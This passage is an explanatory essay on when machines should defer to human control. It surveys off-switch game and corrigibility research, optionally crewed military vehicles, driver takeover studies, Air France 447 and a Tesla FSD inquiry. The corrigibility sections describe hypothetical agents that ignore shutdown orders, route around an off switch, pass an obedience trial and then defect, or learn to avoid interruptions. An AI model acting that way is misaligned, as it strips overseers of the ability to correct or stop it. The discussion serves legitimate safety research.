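This beats acting immediately only if e is below 0.4. A robot that is certain about the act has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance of human error makes deferring worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool on her own. It would be irresponsible to offer her an off switch, because the car's task is clear and her judgement is poor.

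A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the original model, people err mostly when little is at stake, and the robot's estimate of the act's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is then

σ² × (how strongly the human's permission depends on the act's value) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

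The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and disappears if the human's decisions are unrelated to whether the act is good. If the human presses the switch at random, the robot learns nothing about the act from the press. The ferry crew that takes over at random poses the same problem.

Both examples depend on how well people judge the machine, but they seem to lead to opposite conclusions. If people judge it badly, the ferry's owner should leave the crew in control, whereas the robot should stop asking for permission. The conclusions differ because the crew can do the machine's job themselves, while the human in the off-switch game can only allow or forbid the robot's action. The crew can earn 60 by steering the whole way, and they may be good at steering even if they are bad at noticing when a machine is failing.

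Designers sometimes decide in advance when a machine should stop deferring to people, as in the UN rule on driver inputs that would cause a crash. That is reasonable if drivers who steer towards a crash are nearly always mistaken. A robot that estimates e for itself is more worrying, because if its estimate is too high, it will bypass people who could have corrected it.

### Deferring to a rubber stamp

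Blocking a good act and approving a bad one have different effects, so Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give the human one probability of being right about good acts and another for bad ones. Someone who approves everything never blocks a good act or stops a bad one. In the example above, deferring to her is therefore worth 2, the same as acting without asking.

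The robot therefore loses nothing by deferring to her, and she provides no protection. A machine that always asks first can look well controlled even if nobody is checking its requests. Deferring would be the better choice if the person sometimes blocked a bad act and never blocked a good one, even if she missed most of the bad ones.

That assumes the robot loses nothing by asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues note that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results need this assumption. If the delay or annoyance from each question lowers the payoff by 1, the robot in the example should defer only if e is below 0.3. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the practical problem of when to use limited human oversight.

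An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but making it too uncertain about what people want, so that it asks more often, makes it less useful. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty in a version of the game, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Beyond a certain point, adding uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

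### When the objective itself is wrong

The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain about the right things. It treats the human as a source of evidence about what is good, and it interprets that evidence correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programmer gets some of this wrong. ("Incorrigible" here describes a machine that resists correction or shutdown.)

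In Carey's example, a safe act is worth 1, while a risky act is worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds. Only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the machine's code contains a sign error, so that it calculates the risky act's value as either 2 or 54. A machine with the error chooses the risky act in both cases, even though it can learn from the human's order to stop which case it is in.

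The faulty machine causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine treats a shutdown order merely as evidence, because it will ignore the order too.

Carey then makes the shutdown order a fixed override that the machine must obey. The human can now order the safe act first and shut the machine down if it does something else. This plan is worth 1 with a sound machine and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the machine can take a route on which the button doesn't work, the faulty version will take it and the expected loss returns.

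Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a sound machine shuts down and produces nothing. Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" instead gives the machine exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. In the simple version that Carey tests, this works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else.

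Carey's conclusion that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" seems correct, even if Carey's examples break the original theorem's assumptions and so don't disprove it. People need an off switch most when something in the design has gone wrong, and a guarantee that depends on the design being right is weakest in those cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves listed wrongly specified models as a subject for future work.

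Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that can override the rest of the code even if that code is full of errors. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module. Even a perfect module would help only people who realised they should use it, as with the cut-out switches on the Boeing 737 MAX. When an override is reliable, its value depends more on how likely people are to use it.

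*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the machine several separate objectives in a strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the off switch. The machine then doesn't have to be uncertain about what people want. Somebody still has to implement the priorities correctly, but checking a short list may be easier than checking everything the machine has learned about human preferences.

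### A trial period for obedience

Some of the inventors of the off-switch game have also argued against too much obedience. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, considers people who sometimes give bad orders. According to the summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), a machine can serve such people better by working out what they really want and acting on it than by following their literal instructions.

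A machine needs a good model of the people giving it orders to act well on its own judgement. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period, which resembles the case for optionally crewed systems. The machine begins by obeying orders while checking how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are good, it starts to act on its own judgement. Otherwise, it keeps obeying.

Carey describes a machine that would pass this trial and then fail. The machine can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. The human always orders the good one, and the machine predicts this perfectly because its records contain only one action. When the trial ends, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action were shutting down, the machine could ignore shutdown orders indefinitely after a perfect trial.

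The trial failed because the machine evaluated its performance using the same faulty categories it used to act. An independent test with its own record of events might have caught the error. Owners of optionally crewed systems face a similar risk if they judge reliability mainly from the machine's own logs.

### Facts that only one side has

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters about the act, but real operators usually don't. A pilot may know why the mission matters, while the aircraft has better information about the terrain. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a machine may then do better by sometimes acting without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and both have the same goal.

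In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
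| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This is worth 1 overall. The user and assistant do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since at worst that does little harm, and asks only about the newer code. The user still agrees only on version 2.0. This is worth 7/4, the most they can get.

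Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human some extra information can make the machine defer less. Passing on everything the machine has observed reliably helps, because the human can then make the decision alone with nothing lost. The assistant could do that in one sentence, by naming the version its code was for, but a car that needs its driver to take over in ten seconds cannot pass on everything its sensors have detected.

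The off-switch game also assumes that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* therefore includes the lack of other sources among its conditions for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty in the machine and reasonably rational decisions by the human.

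### Machines that learn from being stopped

A machine can also learn by trial and error to avoid its off switch, without reasoning about the switch. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry, so it gets no reward. Going outside then yields an average reward of only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and neglect the boxes outside.

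Orseau and Armstrong call a learning machine safely interruptible if interruptions don't permanently distort what it learns. Over time, it should come to behave as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard learning method, updates its estimate of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow. An interruption changes what the machine does next but not that assumption, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action that really followed, including any that a person forced on the machine, so the machine learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use the action the machine would have chosen itself.

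These results describe long-run behaviour in simple environments where the machine can try everything repeatedly. Interruptions must also be uncertain at first, or the machine may never explore enough. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the approach extends to "policy search" methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. This gap is significant because many of the methods now used to train language models are of this kind.

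This is also in tension with the off-switch game, in which an interruption is useful because the machine learns from it. The warehouse robot should ignore its rescues, since rain doesn't affect how important the boxes are. But if a driver takes over because the car was too close to a cyclist, the car should learn from that. A designer has to tell these two kinds of interruption apart, although a driver taking the wheel looks much the same in both.

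A machine also shouldn't always behave as if nobody will interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong mention a machine that people stop at two o'clock every morning. It should accept the interruption but also prepare for it, by leaving its work in a state where stopping does little harm. They suggest that this may need a completely different solution. A car nearing the end of its motorway section is in a similar position, because the handover is expected and the car can make the driver's job easier by slowing down or choosing the right lane beforehand.

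## What have armed forces learned from vehicles that can run with or without a crew?

In the ferry example, the price of keeping both modes was assumed to be 10. Armed forces have had to estimate it for real aircraft, armoured vehicles and ships, and their estimates vary a lot. A cockpit adds little to a large bomber, but living quarters can change the whole design of a small ship.

*The Case for Optionally Manned Aircraft* (Armed Forces Journal, 2012) defended the US Air Force's plan to make its next bomber, later named the B-21, optionally crewed. A large combat aircraft takes about ten years to design, build and test, and may then fly for another 20 to 40. Software that could plan a mission or recognise targets by itself was unlikely to be ready in ten years, but might well arrive while the bomber was still in service. A purely crewed bomber would need expensive changes to use that software,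 and a purely uncrewed one would depend on it from the start.

An optional crew was therefore the "lowest-cost, lowest-risk path" to more autonomy. Crews could ride along and correct the machine as it did more of the work. If an enemy introduced a weapon that the software couldn't handle, commanders could go back to crewed flight until the software improved.

Designers object that a vehicle built for an optional crew has to carry the crew's equipment even when nobody is aboard. People in an aircraft need air, a tolerable temperature, a view out and a way to escape. For ships, the defence news article *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law From Navy’s Drone Ship*, from TWZ, lists berths, galleys and toilets. Leaving all this out makes a ship simpler and cheaper, and lets designers try shapes that would be impractical with people inside.

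### What a cockpit costs

The extra weight of a cockpit matters most in small aircraft. Armed Forces Journal puts a one-seat cockpit at 17 to 30 percent of the empty weight of an aircraft the size of a fighter or smaller, and cost tends to rise with weight. In the planned bomber, a two-pilot cockpit would weigh about 6,000 pounds, or 4 to 6 percent. Filling that space with fuel instead would add less than 100 nautical miles to a range of 5,000. In a stealthy aircraft, a cockpit is no longer a serious compromise once the empty weight reaches about 30,000 pounds and the fuselage is 45 to 50 feet long.

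The cost of making a bomber optionally crewed also depends on whether designers start with a crewed or an uncrewed aircraft. Equipping a crewed bomber for remote control would add less than 1 percent to its cost, mostly for communications, so a budget for 100 aircraft would buy 99. If designers instead added a cockpit to an uncrewed bomber, the budget for 100 could buy only 94. At the target price of $550 million each, the six forgone bombers would be worth $3.3 billion.

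The Journal weighs the $3.3 billion against savings in testing. Engineers find it hard to test an airframe and its control software at the same time, and having a crew aboard might shorten the work by a year and save up to $500 million. If the crew also prevented one crash, that would save another $550 million. Together these savings would cover only about a third of the $3.3 billion. But aircraft designers told the Journal that an uncrewed bomber would probably need ballast in its nose in place of the cockpit. In that case the cockpit would cost well under 1 percent, and the savings in testing could pay for it.

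NASA specialists reached a similar view about test flights. In *Manned Versus Unmanned Risk and Complexity Considerations for Future Midsized X-planes*, Lechniak and Melton describe a panel of 22 pilots, engineers and other experts who compared three ways of flying an experimental aircraft at least the size of a business jet. The pilot could be on board, fly it remotely from the ground, or monitor it as it followed a programmed route. The panel scored 54 topics, such as escape from the aircraft and loss of the radio link, from 0 (no difficulty) to 5 (a very complex problem). It found that flying with a pilot on board was clearly less risky and less complex than the other two options.

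Much of that advantage came from airspace rules. Edwards Air Force Base, the likely test site, has a separate area for uncrewed aircraft, but limits them there to 10,000 feet and 120 knots, which was too low and slow for the planned research. Outside that area the rules are much stricter, and an unproven uncrewed aircraft may need airspace to itself, a second aircraft to follow it, a system to end the flight in an emergency and closed roads underneath.

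The scores are expert opinions, and the panel assumed that autonomy would not be under test. They are therefore good evidence for putting a pilot in a new airframe, but weaker evidence for doing so when the airframe is proven and the software is new. A pilot aboard a test of new software still makes it easier to get permission to fly, but has to notice when the software is wrong.

### Helicopters with a seat to spare

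Converting an existing aircraft avoids most of the designers' objection, because the cockpit is already there. The US Marine Corps used two converted K-MAX helicopters to carry cargo to bases in Afghanistan between 2011 and 2014. The K-MAX is a single-seat helicopter built to lift loads on a hook. Lockheed Martin and Kaman, the helicopter's manufacturer, had equipped the two to fly with or without a pilot.

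DARPA's ALIAS (Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System) programme extended the idea to aircraft with larger crews. It began more than ten years ago to develop a removable automation kit for many existing aircraft. According to the U.S. Army, the kit was supposed to make flying simpler and safer and let pilots concentrate on the mission, goals that do not require removing the crew. Sikorsky developed its MATRIX software through the programme, and the Black Hawk flight with nobody aboard followed in 2022. DefenseScoop's *Army receives first optionally-piloted Black Hawk helicopter* reports that DARPA awarded Sikorsky $6 million in 2024 to put MATRIX on the H-60Mx, which the Army received in March 2026.

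The H-60Mx is a Black Hawk with two main changes, fly-by-wire controls and the MATRIX autonomy system. Fly-by-wire replaces the mechanical linkages that connect the pilot's controls to the rotors in an ordinary Black Hawk. It turns the pilot's movements into electronic signals, which computers use to move the rotor controls. This makes the helicopter steadier, especially when visibility is poor, but a pilot can still do all the flying. MATRIX can manage a flight from take-off to landing by sending commands through the electronic controls. In principle, switching between pilot and autonomous control means changing which commands the flight computers act on.

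The Army said it planned to test control from the ground and missions that the helicopter flies alone. A crew at a ground station can't reach the cockpit switch that the test pilot used in 2022, and the Army's announcement doesn't explain how that crew would take control, or who would have the final say if people on the ground and in the helicopter disagreed. DARPA says the Army's development command will use the aircraft as a "flying laboratory" and also try it with smaller crews.

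If the tests go well, the Army wants a kit that would fit its hundreds of Black Hawks. It has started calling the H-60Mx "optimally piloted" instead of "optionally piloted", which makes it less clear that the crew is optional.

More recent tests involve a different conversion, the RUC-60, which Near Earth Autonomy and its partners are developing from older Black Hawks to carry up to 8,000 pounds of cargo. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) describes exercises in Tennessee on 19 November 2026. The helicopter took off and landed by itself, followed the terrain at 300 feet, and checked rough landing sites for slopes and other hazards. Operators on the ground more than 45 nautical miles away told it to hold its position.

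With that last command, the remote operators changed the helicopter's task but left the flying to the machine. An order to hold is useful when the destination has become dangerous, but probably not much use when the flight software is failing. The RUC-60 is also supposed to work without continuous contact with the ground, so at times nobody there will be able to give it orders. The exercises show that the machine can do several difficult things in one day, but the company announced the results itself and they don't include a failure rate.

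The B-21 has moved more slowly. When the Air Force unveiled the bomber in December 2022, it had provisions for flying without a crew, but the Air Force had not decided to use them. Its first flight, in November 2023, had a crew. Advocates wanted to leave room for software that might be decades away, so by their own standard this isn't a failure. But the plan has no date or test attached, so it is hard to say what would count as a failure.

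### The vehicle that lost its name

In 2018 the US Army started the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle programme to replace the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle and dates from 1981. Only one bid met the entry criteria, so in January 2020 the Army cancelled the competition, rewrote the requirements and restarted it in five phases, according to European Security & Defence. In June 2023 it chose General Dynamics and American Rheinmetall to build competing prototypes and renamed the vehicle the XM30, dropping "Optionally Manned" from the name.

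The US Army dropped "optionally manned" from the XM30's name but kept the requirement. Congressional Research Service's *The Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, quotes a 2024 Pentagon budget document that still calls the vehicle "optionally manned" and lets the commander decide whether to remove the crew.

However, the same briefing defines "optionally manned" as remote control with no crew inside. That protects soldiers from being killed in the vehicle, but a person is still driving, as with a remotely piloted drone, so remote control alone isn't a hedge against trusting autonomy too soon.

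The first XM30s may not even have remote control. The US government's audit office warned in June 2025 that the programme might move ahead with immature technology, and programme officials said they would field a basic version first and add capabilities later. The magazine European Security & Defence suggests that this version would need the turret and guns, the armour and active defences, the engine and suspension, and the electronics that connect them, but it doesn't list remote driving. The list is a guess, but leaving out remote driving is plausible because the vehicle's main job is to deliver six soldiers, so it will have people aboard anyway.

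For the same reason, the designers' objection is weak here. The XM30 needs room and armour for its passengers even if nobody drives it from inside, so a driver's seat adds relatively little. The uncrewed mode is the expensive addition, because it needs cameras, radio links and remote controls.

Less ambitious automation has already reduced the crew. The XM30 has no one in its turret, so it needs a crew of two instead of the Bradley's three. This saves one person per vehicle at all times, without requiring a commander to decide when to use the automation.

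### From spare berths to a ban

The US Navy began with optionally crewed ships. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office spent about $370 million over three years on uncrewed vessels, and its Overlord project had produced four by the time it ended in December 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The Navy took them over and has used optionally crewed ships such as Ranger and Mariner to prepare for a larger uncrewed fleet. Ranger's tests included launching a missile from a container on its deck.

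In 2025 the Navy merged its plans for large and medium uncrewed ships into one programme, the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC). These ships would carry weapons or sensors in shipping containers. In its request to industry that July, the Navy ranked the features it wanted in three groups. The top group included avoiding collisions autonomously and continuing the mission if communications failed. Living quarters for eight people for up to 14 days were in the bottom group, and the Navy did not request them for the smallest version.

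Navy officers soon argued against having any crew quarters. Captain Matt Lewis, who managed the programme, said that being able to carry people "creates a lot of other requirements and cost and complications". Captain Garrett Miller, whose group operates the test ships, said, "We definitely want unmanned. Period."

Congress then turned this preference into law. Section 130 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, forbids the Navy to sign a construction contract for the first batch of MASCs, called Block 0, until the Secretary of the Navy certifies that the ships will be "purpose-built unmanned vessels engineered to operate without human support systems". The ban also covers advance purchases and contract options, so the Navy can't postpone the decision by starting with a crew-optional design.

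A ship's crew maintains and repairs the ship as well as steering it, so an uncrewed ship has to run without mechanics aboard. Section 122 of the same act addresses this by requiring any construction contract for medium or large uncrewed ships to include a demonstration in which the main propulsion and electrical systems run for at least 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance or repair. Until the Secretary certifies that the demonstration succeeded, the Navy can't accept delivery or pay more than 80 percent of the contract financing (90 percent for a small business).

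This test is demanding for machinery. The Navy's minimum requirement for the main MASC design was a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes only 100 hours to cover. But the test can take place on land and covers only propulsion and electrical power, so a ship could pass even if nobody had tried its navigation software near another vessel.

The Navy cancelled MASC in March 2026, seven months after launching it. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy Cancels and Reboots its $2.1 Billion Drone Boat Rapid Procurement Program* found that the main requirements for the replacement, the Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel Family of Systems, were largely the same. The Navy made a bigger change to how it would buy the ships, planning to skip prototypes and choose from designs that companies could already demonstrate at sea.

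As worded, Section 130's ban on crew-optional designs doesn't cover the cancelled programme's replacement, because the section refers specifically to MASC Block 0. The 720-hour test still applies to the replacement, because Section 122 covers medium and large uncrewed ships in general.

The US Navy ordered 30 uncrewed ships anyway in September 2026, after trials at sea. Ten each will come from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic, at an average of $40 million per ship, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). The first ships are due by the end of September 2027. Marine Link's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026) describes Saronic's 180-foot Marauder as "designed from the keel up for autonomous operations".

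Each company's trials were to last six days, with two days on how well the ship perceived its surroundings, three on avoiding collisions and other safety scenarios, and one on a long mission. Testers can learn a lot in six days if they choose difficult encounters, but they can learn little about rare errors. A ship that made a serious navigation mistake at random about once every two months would have roughly a 90 percent chance of getting through six days without one. The Navy plans to repeat the endurance test and check the autonomy again on the finished ships, which should help, especially where a company used a substitute boat in the trials.

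People can keep some control of an uncrewed ship from a distance. TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* lists an emergency stop for the remote operator among the features that the Navy wants but doesn't require. The stop shuts down the engines and leaves the ship drifting, which may be safe in open water but dangerous in a shipping lane. The same list includes the ability to carry out planned manoeuvres for five days without communications, during which nobody ashore could use the stop. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons separately covers decisions to fire any weapons on board.

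In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, their testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Gassler and Trinque (2026) say the Navy will keep crewed ships alongside uncrewed ones. Rebecca Gassler is in charge of buying the Navy's robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque directs its surface warfare branch. They say a new class of frigate will take the missions that need people aboard, and crewed ships will help keep command of the uncrewed ones in the hardest combat conditions.

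The Navy's fallback is now, in effect, another ship with a crew. If the autonomy performs poorly, commanders can send a frigate, provided that one is free and close enough, but they can't put a crew on the uncrewed ship and continue the mission. This is a weaker fallback for any one voyage, but it may be a better use of money because the Navy doesn't have to pay for berths on 30 ships that would rarely need them. Crews also stay in practice because they sail their own ships every day instead of standing by in case an autonomous system fails.

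### Who decides when the option ends?

| Vehicle | What the option was | What has shaped its future |
|---|---|---|
| H-60Mx | A test method that may lead to a fleet-wide kit | Army tests, with no pass mark in the delivery announcement |
| B-21 | A provision for later software | No decision to fly without a crew when the Air Force unveiled it |
| XM30 | A purchase requirement, for remote control | A plan to field a basic version and add capabilities later |
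| Ranger and Mariner | A test method | The Navy's decision in 2026 to stop prototyping and buy |
| MASC Block 0 | A low-priority wish | A ban by Congress, then cancellation |

The ships are the only case that has led to a clear decision, and the public reasons for it concern cost and urgency more than a record of reliability. Gassler and Trinque call the years of testing with Overlord and Sea Hunter, an older experimental ship, "valuable". But when they explain why the Navy could skip further prototypes, they cite industry investment, the maturity of the technology and market research. The testimony doesn't include how often people had to step in on the test ships, or what would have happened if they hadn't. An optional crew is well placed to collect that evidence, which would have made the decision much easier to assess.

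The 720-hour rule is one example of a written condition. It specifies the systems and the duration, makes a named official responsible, and withholds money until the ship passes. A similar rule for autonomy might require a set number of hours in busy waters without anyone aboard having to intervene. It would also need to count the times when someone should have intervened but didn't.

The Navy was under pressure to decide because each berth it kept would have added to the cost of every new ship. The Army has less reason to hurry with the Black Hawk. The helicopter already has seats for a crew, and the Army has to train pilots for its other helicopters anyway, so it can keep the option of flying with or without a crew for years before choosing between them.

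## Can a person take back control in time?

A cockpit seat or steering wheel preserves the option of switching to human control only if the person can take over before the machine's mistake causes harm. The best evidence on this comes from cars, because researchers have timed thousands of drivers taking over, mostly in simulators.

### From the alarm to steady control

A driver who is watching a film when the car issues a takeover request has six things to do:

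1. Notice the signal.
2. Look up at the road.
3. Understand the scene, including what is behind and beside the car.
4. Choose a response, such as braking or changing lanes.
5. Get hands and feet to the controls and act.
6. Regain steady control of the car.

At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres every second, so a driver who starts to brake three seconds after the signal has already travelled 108 metres.

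In simulators, distracted drivers typically look at the road within a second of the signal to take over and touch the wheel within two. Reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex, and people can do it before they know what is wrong. Understanding the scene takes longer, because the driver has to look in several directions and judge how fast other vehicles are moving. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel therefore shows that the driver has responded, but not that they are ready to steer around a hazard.

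Drivers take even longer to regain steady control. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds, the automation switched off either at regular, predictable times or when drivers had been looking away from the road. Drivers in both conditions needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering, though after the first ten seconds or so they steered more steadily if the switch-off had been predictable. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds.

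### Short warnings and unhurried ones

In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator of a three-lane motorway. They told the drivers that the automation was flawless and gave them a visual search task on a screen, with a running score to keep them absorbed. After about 15 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane. An alarm sounded at that moment, either five or seven seconds before the car would hit the crash. A comparison group drove the same route manually and got no alarm.

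| | Five-second warning | Seven-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, on average | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First deliberate steering, on average | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Acceleration from braking and swerving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| The same, for people driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

With the five-second warning, three drivers stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers given two more seconds spent at least one of them deciding what to do. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. This did no harm because the researchers had left the middle lane empty, but it might have on a real motorway.

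The groups were small, with usable data from 28 drivers in the automated condition and 13 in the manual one, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The difference in acceleration between the two warning times could easily be due to chance. The difference between the automated and manual groups is more convincing. Even with seven seconds' warning, drivers in the automated condition braked and swerved harder than manual drivers who had only five.

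Most handovers ought to be calmer than this, for example when a car approaches its motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, therefore tested 26 drivers with no hazard on the road. The drivers either watched the automation or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so at a simulated 70 mph. In the slowest case, the car would have travelled about 800 metres. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

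A driver who took 25.7 seconds to take back control might have been able to do it in five, since nothing on the road gave them a reason to hurry. But drivers may also have responded faster than they would on a commute. The requests to take over came every 30 to 45 seconds, which gave them plenty of practice and little time to get absorbed in the newspaper.

Eriksson and Stanton warn against using emergency experiments to set the warning time for routine handovers. Seven seconds may be enough to avoid a crash, but a driver who feels rushed may brake harshly or swerve when the road ahead is clear, endangering everyone behind. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that drivers typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take back control when they are under no time pressure.

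### The slowest drivers

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from the signal or hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press, which leaves out the return to steady control. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown, while people who had to brake at a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average.

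Comparisons within the same study show what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of only a visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert come from five or fewer studies each. Closing one's eyes in a laboratory is also much milder than falling asleep on the way home from a night shift. The effect of holding a device is better supported and easy to explain, because the driver has to put it down and move their arms. Older drivers weren't consistently slower, perhaps because they were more cautious and less absorbed in other tasks.

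The slowest drivers determine how many cars crash, so an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control doesn't show that a ten-second warning is enough. In some studies, some drivers didn't respond at all, and the published averages leave them out. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and spread of response times rise together (correlation 0.82), so a change that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest ones by more.

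As a rough model, suppose takeover times follow a skewed (log-normal) distribution with an average of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Holding a device adds 1.33 seconds to the average and increases the standard deviation in proportion.

| Warning time | Distance at 130 km/h | Too slow, hands free | Too slow, holding a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 250 m | 1 in 47 | 1 in 10 |
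| 10 s | 360 m | 1 in 370 | 1 in 45 |
| 20 s | 720 m | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 3,900 |

Picking up a phone raises the average response time by less than half, but makes a driver about five times as likely to miss a seven-second deadline and eight times as likely to miss a ten-second one. These estimates assume a particular curve for response times. The curve probably overstates failures in obvious emergencies, when people hurry, but it understates them for drivers who are asleep or ill, because it doesn't account for them. Zhang and colleagues say their data can't establish a safe warning time, partly because crashes may come from responses slower than 99.999 percent of others.

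Drivers who took over quickly did not always do so safely. In several of the studies, they braked or steered severely when they had little time. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow driver is in no danger, and only five used a real car.

### Air France Flight 447

Airline pilots are trained for takeovers, and at cruising altitude they often have minutes to sort out a problem. The crew of Air France Flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, had more than four. The 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence:

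1. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed.
2. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also changed to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling, which is when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.
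3. About a second later, one co-pilot announced that he had the controls. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed.
4. Some 45 seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The co-pilot kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft stalled.
5. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection. By then the aircraft was falling fast.
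6. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

The pilot had the controls almost at once, which was an excellent takeover by the measure used in the driving experiments, but he failed at the third step, understanding the scene. The aircraft had been flying level, and holding its attitude and thrust roughly constant would have kept it safe while the crew worked out the fault. The probes cleared within about a minute, but according to the BEA, the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

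The stall warning made this harder. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the reading as invalid and silenced the warning. It therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The co-pilots had also not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and they may separately have lost some skill through years of relying on the autopilot.

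The crash of Air France 447 shows that extra minutes may not help a crew that has misunderstood the problem. But that outcome may not be typical, since other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control.

### When the request comes late or never

Flight 447's autopilot disconnected with an alarm, but a driver relying on automation may not get a warning. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so its driver has to watch the road at all times. The car also has software that should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. The US road safety agency is investigating whether this software fails in glare, fog and airborne dust.

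NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026. According to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the inquiry covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Investigators are also looking at six incidents that may be related. In the crashes they had reviewed, the software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. They found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

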